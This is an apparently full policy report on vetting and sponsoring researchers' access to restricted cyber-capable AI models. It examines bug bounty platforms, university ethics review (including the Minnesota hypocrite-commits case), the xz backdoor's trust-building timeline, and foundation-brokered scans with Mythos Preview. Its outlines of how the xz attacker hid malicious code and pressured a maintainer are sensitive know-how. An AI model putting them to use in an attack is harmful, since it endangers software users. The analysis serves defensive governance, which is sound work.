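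More access to strong models could increase the number of invalid reports. It could also reduce that number if researchers used the models to test their findings before submitting them, because a working proof-of-concept exploit can show that many kinds of flaw are real. Trail of Bits quoted one maintainer who found the reports from Patch the Planet better than any others the project had received that year, but it chose the quotation to promote the programme, and its engineers had checked each finding. A platform that sponsored a researcher could require her to check her findings too, and suspend her access to the model if she kept submitting invalid reports.

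### An employee who misused reports, and researchers under sanctions

In July 2022, HackerOne disclosed that an employee had taken researchers' vulnerability reports and resubmitted them to the affected customers under a false name, hoping to collect the rewards. He had access to the reports for about two and a half months and contacted seven customers. One of them, suspicious of a threatening message, asked HackerOne to investigate. The company identified him from its access logs within a day, cut off his access and later dismissed him. It also promised better logging and stronger defences against insiders.

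HackerOne's logs allowed it to trace the culprit quickly, but the company had not detected him itself. As with the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, stricter checks on researchers could not have stopped an insider. The danger would be greater at a platform that also hosted a restricted model, because a dishonest employee would have access to unpatched flaws in many companies' systems and a tool for turning them into exploits. Staff who run the model should therefore not be able to browse customers' reports, and someone outside the platform should review the logs for both the model and the reports.

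Researchers also have to trust the platform with their personal information. *Mishandling of hackerone clear background checks* (frozensolid, 2021) reported that HackerOne's background checks had disclosed other hackers' information.

Sanctions can make a platform less reliable for its researchers. Synack excludes residents of several countries under American sanctions or trade restrictions, including Iran, Cuba, China and Russia, and Intigriti checks its researchers against sanctions lists daily. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, HackerOne paused payments to researchers in Russia and Belarus, but Ukrainians also found they couldn't withdraw their earnings. HackerOne apologised to them and said it would pay those living outside the sanctioned regions. Its chief executive at the time, Mårten Mickos, announced that blocked earnings would go to UNICEF, then clarified that they would be donated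 only if the researcher asked.

HackerOne had to comply with legal restrictions, but it initially applied them to people they didn't cover. If a platform were a researcher's only route to a model, she could lose both her income and her access because of a mistake about her country. The model's developer could require the platform to give a reason whenever it suspends someone, so that a payment problem wouldn't automatically close an account that was still legal.

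## Ethical oversight and sponsorship by universities

Bug bounty platforms know researchers mainly through their submitted reports. A university may have taught a researcher for years, can discipline her for breaking its rules, and usually has an ethics board that can stop a harmful study before it starts. Universities therefore seem well placed to sponsor access to restricted cyber models, though their suitability depends largely on whether their ethics boards would review this kind of work.

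### What an ethics board decides

An ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board, reads the plan for a study and asks whom it might harm, whether those people have agreed to take part, and whether the likely benefits justify the risks. This is ethical review. The same project may need three other decisions, shown here for the researcher who found the flaw in the compression library:

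| Decision | Who usually makes it | What they would ask about her project |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical review | Ethics board | Could the exploit hurt people who use the library, and is the risk justified? |
| Scientific review | Funders and peer reviewers | Will her test show that attackers could really use the flaw? |
| Legal clearance | University lawyers and export-control staff | May she send the exploit to a maintainer abroad? |
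| Security vetting | The developer or a sponsor | Is she who she claims to be, and has she misused such tools before? |

A researcher can pass personal vetting but fail ethics review, because an honest, well-qualified professor can still design a study that harms people. The reverse is also possible, as when a student with a conviction for hacking designs a harmless study.

Ethics boards in the United States work under federal regulations called the Common Rule, which protect human subjects. A human subject is a living person from whom a researcher gets data by intervening or interacting with them, or about whom the researcher gets identifiable private information. The compression library project has no human subjects, because the researcher is attacking a copy of a program on her own machine. A board would probably conclude that it had nothing to review, and it might say the same if she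 were writing an exploit for the software in an insulin pump. A letter from a board stating that a project is "not human subjects research" therefore doesn't mean that anybody has considered the project's dangers, and a developer would be wrong to accept it as evidence of safety.

### How the Menlo Report adapted the rules to computing

The Common Rule grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out three ethical principles for medical and behavioural research. A group of computer scientists, lawyers and US government funders later adapted them to computing, a process that Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, have studied. The result was *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which has four principles:

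- **Respect for persons:** people take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and researchers also consider those who are affected without being the target.
- **Beneficence:** researchers systematically assess harms and benefits, and try to reduce the harms.
- **Justice:** the burdens and benefits of research fall fairly on different people.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** researchers check the relevant laws, are open about their methods and results, and answer for their actions. This principle is new.

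In the most important change for security research, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues wanted reviewers to apply these principles based on whether a project has "human-harming potential" instead of whether it has human subjects. A computing researcher can affect thousands of people without meeting any of them, for instance by interfering with malware that controls their computers, or with the controllers in a power plant. The report also counts criminals among the parties to consider, because they can use a published vulnerability to plan attacks.

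Under this approach, a board reviewing the compression library case would ask where the researcher will store the exploit, what would happen if somebody stole it before the maintainers had a fix, and when she plans to publish. A developer would want a sponsor to have checked the same things.

However, *The Menlo Report* recommended no way of enforcing its principles, so boards could choose whether to adopt the broader test. EPIC (2012), an American privacy organisation, objected that the principles were non-binding and gave individuals few rights, and urged the government to follow federal privacy law instead.

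The principles also spread slowly. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study for a November 2026 security conference, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues searched the calls for papers of the field's four leading conferences. The earliest reference to the Menlo Report they found was from 2022, ten years after it came out. Researchers they interviewed thought the report was not very "actionable".

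### The hypocrite commits case

From 2018, a research group at the University of Minnesota contributed roughly 400 bug fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In August 2020, members of the group set out to test whether somebody could slip a vulnerability into the kernel by disguising it as a minor improvement. They called such a change a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code).

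The researchers sent kernel maintainers four such patches from Gmail accounts under invented names, without telling them about the experiment. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, later reconstructed what happened in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). Maintainers caught three of the patches and accepted the fourth, which turned out to be correct because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. One maintainer spent time teaching a sender who seemed to be a beginner how to repair a patch that the sender knew was bad.

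The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading conferences, accepted the resulting paper on 21 November. Sarah Jamie Lewis, a privacy researcher, publicly questioned its ethics the next day, and in December she and others wrote to the symposium. According to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*, the researchers had not asked the university's ethics board for approval beforehand, because they didn't regard the study as human research. The board appears to have exempted the study in December, about four months after the researchers sent the patches.

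This was a questionable decision even under the Common Rule, since the researchers had interacted with maintainers and studied how they responded. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one person who had complained to the symposium argued that the work was clearly research on human subjects and that wasting maintainers' time was a harm. Another reader thought that putting a bad patch in the same category as medical abuses trivialised those abuses, and pointed out that employers send their staff fake phishing emails. A third replied that somebody senior at the company will have authorised those emails. Nobody with authority over the kernel had authorised the patches, so the Minnesota researchers lacked the kind of permission that a penetration tester needs.

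On 6 April 2021, after seven months of silence, the group sent a few more low-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, suspected that the experiment had resumed. On 20 April he asked the community to reject everything from the university, and the next day he began reverting its earlier contributions until somebody had reviewed them again. The university later said that the new patches were honest work from a different project.

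The Linux Foundation then sent the university a list of demands. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, one was that future ethics reviews should normally ensure the consent of the people involved in an experiment. The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew the paper on 26 April.

The advisory board published its audit on 5 May. Reviewers examined 435 contributions and found 349 correct. Another 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and other developers had already fixed 25 more. Of the remaining 22, twelve no longer mattered, nine predated the research group, and one was a change its author wanted removed. More than 80 developers helped with the work, as Kroah-Hartman acknowledged in TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering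 confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed" and promised to educate staff and students about research ethics.

### A sponsor that missed the risk

A developer checking the researchers' identity and record would probably have approved them, because they worked for a real university and had contributed hundreds of useful fixes. The problem was the study itself, and the body that might have stopped it apparently considered it only afterwards. A developer that relies on a university's ethical oversight should therefore ask, before giving researchers access, for proof that somebody has reviewed the particular project.

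It should also ask what the reviewers looked at. The kernel requires contributors to agree to a legal statement about the code they submit, and does not accept that statement under a false name. The advisory board noted that the university appeared to have let researchers agree to it under fake identities. A lawyer could have spotted this by reading the kernel's published rules, without knowing anything about memory errors.

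Universities may also have a financial reason to overlook such problems. Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer who sat on the advisory board, suggested in a comment at LWN that Minnesota almost had to deny that this was human subjects research. The National Science Foundation had funded it, and he thought an admission might oblige the university to repay the grant. He was speculating, but any sponsor that would lose money by admitting a mistake has a similar reason not to admit it.

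Punishing the whole institution seems to have worked quickly. After five months of criticism from other researchers, the team had only written a clarification, but it withdrew the paper six days after the ban. The team was also under pressure from international news coverage and the Linux Foundation's demands. But banning an institution gives colleagues and administrators who had no part in a study a reason to care about it.

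The same ban was poorly targeted because it applied to anyone with a university email address, including people who had never heard of the experiment, while the deceptive patches had come from Gmail. The kernel developers, who were the victims, bore most of the burden of the audit. The advisory board searched separately for members of the group who used private addresses, but missed a visiting student who had sent four patches from a private address. The university found and reported the omission. An AI developer that suspends a university will similarly need the university's help to work out who did what, which is a reason to promise lighter treatment to universities that cooperate. Suspending only the laboratory at fault would be easier if every account recorded the researcher, the project and the supervisor.

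### Ethics rules at security conferences

Security researchers have to satisfy conferences as well as universities. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P (which accepted the Minnesota paper), ACM CCS and NDSS. Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from these conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, including several who had chaired them. Nine of the 20 mentioned the hypocrite commits paper when explaining why the field had become more sensitive to ethics, though one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way.

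IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it, question its authors and advise the conference chairs, who decide. CCS has no central committee and leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

For its 2025 security conference, USENIX made an ethics section mandatory, although its *USENIX Security '25 Ethics Guidelines* left researchers free to use other methods of analysis. Hantke and colleagues report that more than 20% of papers failed in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, USENIX (2025) required a separate appendix and threatened to reject unread any paper that lacked one. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, the appendix had to include an analysis of everyone the research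 might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is meant to help with this analysis and works through several papers from its authors' laboratory.

For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the appendix optional again, though it still strongly encourages one and allows the chairs to reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect established methods to need little analysis and want to save the effort for research with new or substantial risks. This seems reasonable, since some researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues had warned that too many rules would encourage box-ticking and lead people to have language models write their ethics sections.

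Conference committees have some advantages over university boards. Their members understand exploits, most of them don't work for the researcher's university, and they can withhold the publication she wants. But they see the work after it is finished, and rejecting a paper about an exploit doesn't remove the exploit. The maintainers had dealt with the patches months before IEEE S&P accepted the Minnesota paper.

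Hantke and colleagues discuss two proposals for earlier review. Researchers could register a study before starting it, as medical researchers do, or several institutions could share a federated review board. A federated board would suit restricted models well, because a university could have specialists elsewhere review a project before the developer opened the account.

### What universities could supply, and what they lack

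Supervision is probably the most useful thing a university can offer. A supervisor who meets a doctoral student every week knows what she is supposed to be working on. If he sees her prompts, he is more likely than a developer's reviewer to recognise one unrelated to her research.

The university can also suspend or dismiss an employee or expel a student, which a developer can't do. These penalties would normally hurt more than losing an account, but the university can impose them only on current members. The researcher with the compression library has left her teaching job there, so the university could do little to her beyond withdrawing its recommendation.

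Some security groups have laboratories where students can run malicious software on machines that aren't connected to the internet. Many research universities also have an export-control office, whose staff could check whether a foreign colleague may lawfully use the model or receive an exploit.

Hantke and colleagues cite earlier research that found ethics boards often lack people who understand the technology, and their interviewees pointed out that many countries have no such boards. Researchers cannot be relied on to make up for this either. Only seven of the 20 people interviewed had any training in ethics, and this small sample probably included a larger share of people interested in ethics than the field as a whole.

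Speed is another problem. A board that meets once a month can take weeks to answer, while Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. A researcher working on an urgent flaw might reasonably apply directly to Anthropic instead.

Boards also tend not to follow a study once they have approved the plan, unless the researcher reports a change or a problem. A project with a restricted model can change within an afternoon. Suppose a student has approval to test the compression library, and the model's output shows that a hospital scanner uses the same faulty code. Testing the scanner would be a different project with different risks, but the board would hear about it only if she or her supervisor recognised the difference and stopped to ask.

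A university that wanted to sponsor access could set up a separate review for this research and adopt the distinction that USENIX now makes between routine and risky work:

1. The researcher writes a page saying which software she will test, who owns the systems, where she will keep any exploit and whom she will tell about the flaw.
2. If she is testing her own copy of a program on an isolated machine, one security specialist reads the page and answers within two working days.
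3. If the project involves live systems, other people's data or deception, the specialist and the ethics board review it together.
4. Her supervisor reads a sample of her prompts each month, and a new target requires a new page.

The third step would have caught the Minnesota study if the researchers had described it honestly. Every project would require some specialist time from the university. Monthly sampling would be the hardest part to sustain, since supervisors are busy and would rarely find anything.

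### Four invitations per researcher

OpenAI already uses a simple form of vouching inside universities, though not for its restricted cyber models. In the summer of 2026 it announced free access to its general models for 100,000 academics through 2027. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must work at a selected university with high research activity, prove their affiliation, and describe their research and how they plan to use the models. Each approved researcher may then invite up to four collaborators from the same institution.

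The collaborators have to prove their affiliation too, but the announcement doesn't mention any check on their research or plans. They also count towards the total of 100,000. If everybody used all four invitations, OpenAI would have to assess the research of only 20,000 people, and the other 80,000 would get in because a colleague chose them.

This saves a lot of work, and the professor who sends the invitation probably does know whether a colleague is a serious scientist. But the announcement mentions no penalty for inviting somebody who misuses the account. That is tolerable for a general model that keeps its ordinary safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* values the package at roughly a $200-a-month subscription, so people without an invitation could buy something similar. If a professor invites someone carelessly, OpenAI mostly loses some free computing.

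For a restricted cyber model, an invitation would have to work more like sponsorship. The professor might lose her own access if she failed to supervise the people she invited, and the developer could require her to name the project each of them was joining. A limit of four would help, because a professor can supervise four people much more closely than forty.

Some good researchers would also not get invitations. A professor with six doctoral students has to leave two out, and may invite those she likes or those working on her own grant. Students who have fallen out with their supervisor would need another way to apply. Nobody at a small teaching college could invite anyone, because OpenAI's programme excludes such colleges.

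### Publications, grants and caution

*Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013), a companion to the Menlo Report, acknowledged that academics face pressure to publish quickly, win tenure and deliver on grants, and that this pressure can conflict with ethics. Restricting access to AI models would add to it, because a group with access could find flaws that its rivals could not, and a student whose access arrived six months late might see another university publish first.

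The people who review projects have different incentives. An ethics board or university lawyer gets no credit for a good paper but may get the blame for an attack. The department will probably approve too many projects, and the lawyers too few. An outside specialist on a fixed fee, like the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, would have less reason to favor approval or rejection.

Universities with a strong security group would find much of this easier. They have people who can tell whether an exploit is properly contained, and often a suitable laboratory and contacts among software maintainers. But these experts are likely to be friends, rivals or co-authors of the applicant. USENIX doesn't let reviewers assess papers by anyone at their own institution, recent collaborators, or their own current or former students. Under the same rules, nobody in the group could review a colleague's application,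 so the university would still need outside reviewers. Expertise alone didn't protect Minnesota, where the people who understood the kernel best included those who had designed the experiment.

A university without a security group has nobody who can judge an exploit. Its board might refuse every request, or approve every request because of a professor's reputation, and a developer would have trouble telling which from the paperwork. The university could still confirm that a student is enrolled, name the person responsible for her and discipline her. A shared board could provide the technical judgement, and a better-equipped university nearby could provide the isolated machine. A student who works on security alone at a small university has few colleagues to learn from or to vouch for her skill, so she may need this arrangement more than anyone in a well-known group.

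## Standing in a community: open-source foundations and the xz backdoor

A university can discipline only its own staff and students, and many of the people who keep open-source software secure belong to no such institution. Other programmers know them by their patches and bug fixes, sometimes without knowing their real names. Community standing is the trust people earn through this visible work. An open-source foundation could use it to vouch for people whom universities and bounty platforms miss, but the attacker behind the xz backdoor, discovered in 2024, earned that trust in order to abuse it.

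### What a record of contributions shows

Open-source projects do most of their work in public, so anyone can read a contributor's code, reviewers' objections and her replies. A five-year record is strong evidence that she is skilled, reliable and familiar with a particular program. It is weaker evidence of her identity, because anyone can submit a patch under an invented name, and all it shows about her purpose is that nobody has caught her doing harm.

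A foundation usually doesn't employ the maintainers of the projects it supports, who may be volunteers or work for companies that use the software. It therefore can't set their hours, read their messages or fire them, and maintainers who dislike its decisions can copy the code and continue elsewhere. If a maintainer misused a restricted model, a foundation could stop her grant or ask the project to remove her, but it would have less power over her than a university has over a doctoral student. It would also know less about her daily work, and most of what it could tell the model's developer would come from the public record and other maintainers.

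### The xz backdoor, 2021 to 2024

xz is a set of tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. On several of them, including Debian and Fedora, the program that lets administrators log in remotely also loaded xz's code. Somebody who controlled xz could therefore hide a backdoor in it and run commands on other people's machines without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how a person or group using the name Jia Tan gained that control from Lasse Collin, who had designed the xz format and maintained the software.

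| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless patch to the xz mailing list |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts a change from Tan for the first time |
| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin writes that Tan is "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan adds changes to the code directly |
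| 18 March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| June 2023 | "Hans Jansen" contributes a speed improvement that the backdoor later relies on |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Tan adds the hidden code and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 25–28 March 2024 | Jansen asks Debian, and Tan asks Ubuntu, to adopt version 5.6.1 |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software engineer, reports the backdoor privately to Debian and other Linux distributors |

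Tan's early patches still look sound. When Kumar first complained that Tan's work was being ignored, Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. In June 2022 Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and then asked why Collin didn't pass the project on.

The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data, so they were probably fake. Standing depends on what people do and on what others think of them. The attacker seems to have done real work but invented the people who complained.

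Tan gained more control after becoming a maintainer. In March 2023, Tan changed the settings of an automated testing service so that its bug reports about xz went to Tan. The Intercept (2024) notes that Tan could by then add code without anyone's approval. In March 2024, days before the backdoor's discovery, Collin proposed listing Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

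Freund found the backdoor by chance, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0. According to Vivian Voss, a software blogger, he was investigating an unexpected half-second delay. The malicious versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora. If he had ignored the delay, they might have reached the stable editions that companies run on their servers.

### How much a patient attacker changes

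When Tan published version 5.6.0, the identity had a record of almost 28 months of useful contributions. A foundation that vouched for contributors based on their record would have vouched for Tan. So would Collin, the project's founder, who trusted his co-maintainer. A security specialist quoted by Duo pointed out that the attacker was the person "legitimately authorized to publish" the software.

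Requiring a long record can even raise the share of attackers among the people who qualify. Suppose 10,000 people, 10 of them attackers, start contributing to open-source projects, and a foundation vouches only for those still doing good work two years later. If 5% of the honest newcomers last that long, about 500 of them qualify. If one attacker also lasts, the rule has kept out the other nine, but the attackers' share has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500 because honest people gave up even more often. A long record lowers the odds that somebody is an attacker only if attackers are less likely than honest people to build one, and a salaried attacker may be more likely to.

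The rule still makes an attack slower and more expensive, which matters more for restricted models than it did for xz. A backdoor in xz would have been valuable whenever it was installed. If open models catch up with Mythos Preview within a year or so, as some developers have forecast, two years of work would be a poor way to get access to Mythos Preview. But an attacker could aim for whichever model is newest by then, or use an existing identity.

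The Tan identity also contributed to libarchive, another compression project. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, drew attention to a change Tan had made there, which stopped the program from filtering control characters out of its error messages. The change had looked minor, and the developers reversed it after the xz backdoor was discovered.

### Identity checks, second reviewers and limits

If xz had required maintainers to show identity documents, the attacker would have needed a forged passport or a real person willing to be named. That would have deterred some criminals, but a government agency can issue genuine papers. The requirement also wouldn't have stopped Kumar and Ens, who needed only email addresses to put pressure on Collin. Its main benefit would have been to give investigators a name to start from afterwards. Without one, Colomar searched the project's history for clues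 (*Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, 2024). Tukaani, the project behind xz, warns in its review of the code that oddities in the recorded time zones have mundane explanations.

Identity checks burden honest people who use pseudonyms, for instance because they fear harassment or a hostile government. A foundation could check a contributor's documents and tell the AI developer only her pseudonym. The foundation would then hold a list of real names that attackers would want to steal. It would also need the AI developer's agreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently verify individual applicants themselves.

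A less intrusive check is to ask her to sign a message with the cryptographic key that signed her earlier work. This shows that she controls the key, so a stranger cannot simply claim her record. Tan would have passed, though, so this check alone could justify only limited access.

Having a second person review every change is a more direct defence, but on xz the review would have needed to cover more than the visible code. Collin reworked and accepted the Jansen change that the backdoor later used. Tan hid most of the malicious code in test files, which people rarely read, and put the script that activated it only in the package that users download. A reviewer would have had to build that package independently and compare the result with the released version. The reviewer would also have to be someone the first person hadn't recruited. Collin had no such person, and a volunteer project can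 meet this requirement only by finding another skilled volunteer.

A developer that required two maintainers to recommend each applicant would face the same difficulty, because Tan and Jansen could have recommended each other. The second recommendation would be worth more if the foundation chose someone from another project who had worked with the applicant to give it.

Limiting the access that came with standing worked better at xz. In his statement *xz backdoor*, Collin says that Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub, including one part of its website. Collin alone controlled the main site and his own copy of the code. After the discovery, he could remove the web address that Tan controlled and move the project back to servers Tan had never accessed.

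A developer could apply the same idea by giving a maintainer a restricted model that works only on her own project's code, in an environment that a foundation hosts. A malicious maintainer would gain less from this than from open access, since she can already put a backdoor in her own software. She could still use the model to find flaws in versions that people have installed. She could also copy another project's code into hers and have the model examine it, so the host would have to check for unfamiliar code. No one would have to reveal their name publicly. The arrangement would suit most maintainers, who mainly want to secure their own software, but it would do little for a researcher who studies many projects.

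### Alpha-Omega and the curl scan

Foundations were already brokering access to a restricted model in 2026. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, which passed the task to Alpha-Omega, a fund it runs to improve open-source security. Alpha-Omega approached Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, who describes what followed in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

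Stenberg accepted and signed a contract. Weeks passed, and he heard that a problem somewhere had delayed his access. Eventually somebody who already had the model offered to run a scan for him instead, and he agreed. He didn't much mind not using the model himself, as he had little time to experiment with prompts. He doesn't say what caused the delay or whether Alpha-Omega, Anthropic or somebody else was responsible.

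The report, dated 6 May, covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl already documented and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described, with few mistakes, about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities.

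Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. But curl was a hard test because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Anthropic reported later in May that outside firms and its own staff had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical in open-source projects, and that 90.6% were real. Five findings from one heavily tested project can't contradict that figure, but they show how much a maintainer's judgement still adds after a scan.

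Stenberg is one of the world's best-known maintainers and still waited weeks, so his case is weak evidence that a foundation can bring in obscure people quickly. It is better evidence that a maintainer can benefit without an account, provided somebody competent runs the scan and the project has people to check the results.

Many open-source projects are struggling to keep up with reports of security flaws. Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had very little capacity left, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By 22 May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75, though many of the reports were recent. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for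 the AI Era*, 2026). Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. At GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, reports of flaws found without AI had become moderately unusual (GNOME, 2026).

Access to a stronger model might bring maintainers in this position more work than help. A foundation that brokers access would do more good if it also supplied people to fix what the model finds.

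### Akrites

On 25 June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a project to supply them. Its shared team receives vulnerability reports about important open-source software, prepares fixes and coordinates disclosure. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), the project's founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, IBM, Citi, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. The Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language, is the only listed founder whose main purpose is to support an open-source project.

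Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, described its procedure to Infosecurity Magazine. In outline:

1. Members and automated tools send in reports. Anyone who wants Akrites' help must also submit a patch.
2. The team ranks the reports using lists of priorities that members define.
3. It tests the proof-of-concept exploit and the proposed fix, and merges duplicates.
4. It sets a period of secrecy according to the project's own policy, and its engineers send the patch to the maintainers for review.
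5. Once the maintainers have accepted the patch and the secrecy has ended, Akrites publishes the details.

The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws* adds that each report starts at the strictest level of confidentiality, so only the people assigned to the case can see it. Each member pays fees and lends one to ten engineers. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that thousands of reports had arrived before the platform was ready, and that Robinson estimated 30% were duplicates.

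Akrites handles flaws that people have already found, and its published procedure doesn't include sponsoring anybody's access to a model. It does have much of what an intermediary would need to run a model on a researcher's behalf, including specialists who test exploits and existing contacts among maintainers. The researcher with the flaw in the compression library could ask such a team to write the exploit, test it and show the result to the maintainers. Under the current rules, she would first have to write a patch, and her report might then wait behind those that members had prioritized.

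Robinson also expects to offer maintainers security tools from a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, so that they can look for flaws themselves. That would help maintainers who have time to use such tools but no access to them.

### The dispute over the "maintainer of last resort"

Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that nobody maintains, and to release the fixes itself. Robinson estimated that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use, and the wide range shows how uncertain the figure is. *weekend at bernies* (2026) describes the type of package he means, one that millions of people download every week although nobody maintains it any more.

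The promise led to an argument on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. Eli Schwartz wrote that he had heard Akrites would take over projects that didn't fix flaws "fast enough", and that members could pay their dues in AI computing credits. He thought the money should have gone to exhausted maintainers long ago. Yves-Alexis Perez, a Debian developer, quoted Schwartz's message and asked for the evidence. David Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the announcement promised a takeover only where a package "has no active maintainer". That answered the claim about slow projects but not the one about credits, for which Schwartz had given no source.

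Sebastian Pipping then asked what "active" meant, and how many weeks without a fix would make somebody inactive. The founders' documents differ. The press release refers to packages with no active maintainer, while Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter published the same day, refers to packages with "no one maintaining" them, which is a much harder test to meet. Pipping had asked for an official definition, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer who banned the University of Minnesota, suggested that an essay on Alpha-Omega's website might explain the method.

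Jacob Bachmeyer saw a parallel with xz, where complaints that nobody was maintaining the project had helped Tan become a maintainer. Collin was slow in 2022, but he answered his email and hadn't lost interest. A rule that counted only recent changes might have classed him as inactive. An attacker could exploit such a rule by flooding a tired volunteer with reports and then pointing to the backlog.

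On the other hand, a body like Akrites might have protected xz. Collin needed help, and only a stranger was offering it. Engineers with known employers would have been safer, as long as he could accept or refuse them himself. Demi Marie Obenour, whose message Bachmeyer was answering, also argued in Akrites' favour that companies want a guarantee that somebody will fix flaws within a set time, and that one maintainer who sometimes takes a holiday can't give it, even for good pay.

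Francis Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, said in the discussion that Akrites would normally check a finding and prepare a patch before contacting a project, and would use the project's existing reporting process. He didn't define "active" either. A fair rule might require repeated attempts to reach the maintainer, a public notice and a way for the maintainer to return.

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that keeping a flaw secret makes sense when AI models can find it again, and fears that secrecy will delay fixes. The 30% of reports that duplicate others partly support him, since separate people are clearly finding the same flaws. But the other 70% had apparently reached Akrites only once, and publishing those flaws without a fix would help attackers. The stronger worry may be that Akrites gathers thousands of unpatched flaws in one place. Like the bounty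 platform whose employee misused its reports, it has to watch its own staff, many of whom will be on loan from other companies.

### Grants from AI companies

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and GitHub to help maintainers cope with AI-generated reports. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation security body, manage the money. Until then, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants totaling just over $20 million. It later provided the first funding for Akrites.

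Alpha-Omega takes money from Anthropic and has decided, at least in part, which maintainers to approach about Anthropic's model. If Anthropic turned down a maintainer Alpha-Omega had recommended, Alpha-Omega would have to challenge one of its own funders. It might also hesitate to say publicly that a model performed poorly or that access took too long. Stenberg was free to say both because he speaks for curl.

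There is no public evidence that a donor has told Alpha-Omega whom to choose. The number of donors also offers some protection. The seven names represent five separate companies, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, but these five compete with each other, and losing one wouldn't end the fund. However, all five sell AI models or access to them, so none has much reason to pay for a campaign to slow down automated scanning, even if overworked maintainers wanted one.

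Akrites's procedure gives its members influence over priorities. Robinson cited reports from two corporate security projects, Lightwell and Athena, as examples of what members' lists would put first. Lightwell is a commercial service from IBM and Red Hat whose early customers are mostly banks. The banks' priorities will often match everyone else's because they use the same common libraries. A package that matters mainly to small clinics or schools could wait longer, and none of the founders has an obvious reason to object.

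Refusing the money would leave maintainers worse off, and few other donors have offered as much. A foundation could take it and still stay somewhat independent of its donors. They could commit funds for several years, so that an unwelcome decision didn't put the next payment at risk, and maintainers could elect some of the people who choose whom to recommend. The foundation could also publish how many maintainers asked for access, how many got it and how long they waited. The curl delay became public only because Stenberg wrote about it, and a less prominent maintainer who waited just as long might have had no audience.

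## Public mandate and capacity of national incident response teams

A foundation that depends on donations from AI companies may hesitate to challenge them about access. A national CSIRT has less reason to hesitate, because its funding and tasks normally come from a government. It also already coordinates between the researchers who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them. But vetting people for access to restricted cyber models would be a new job, and the specialists who would do it are already dealing with a surge in reported flaws.

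### Mandate and capacity

A public mandate is a task that a law or a government gives to an institution. Capacity is the staff, skill, money and time to carry it out.

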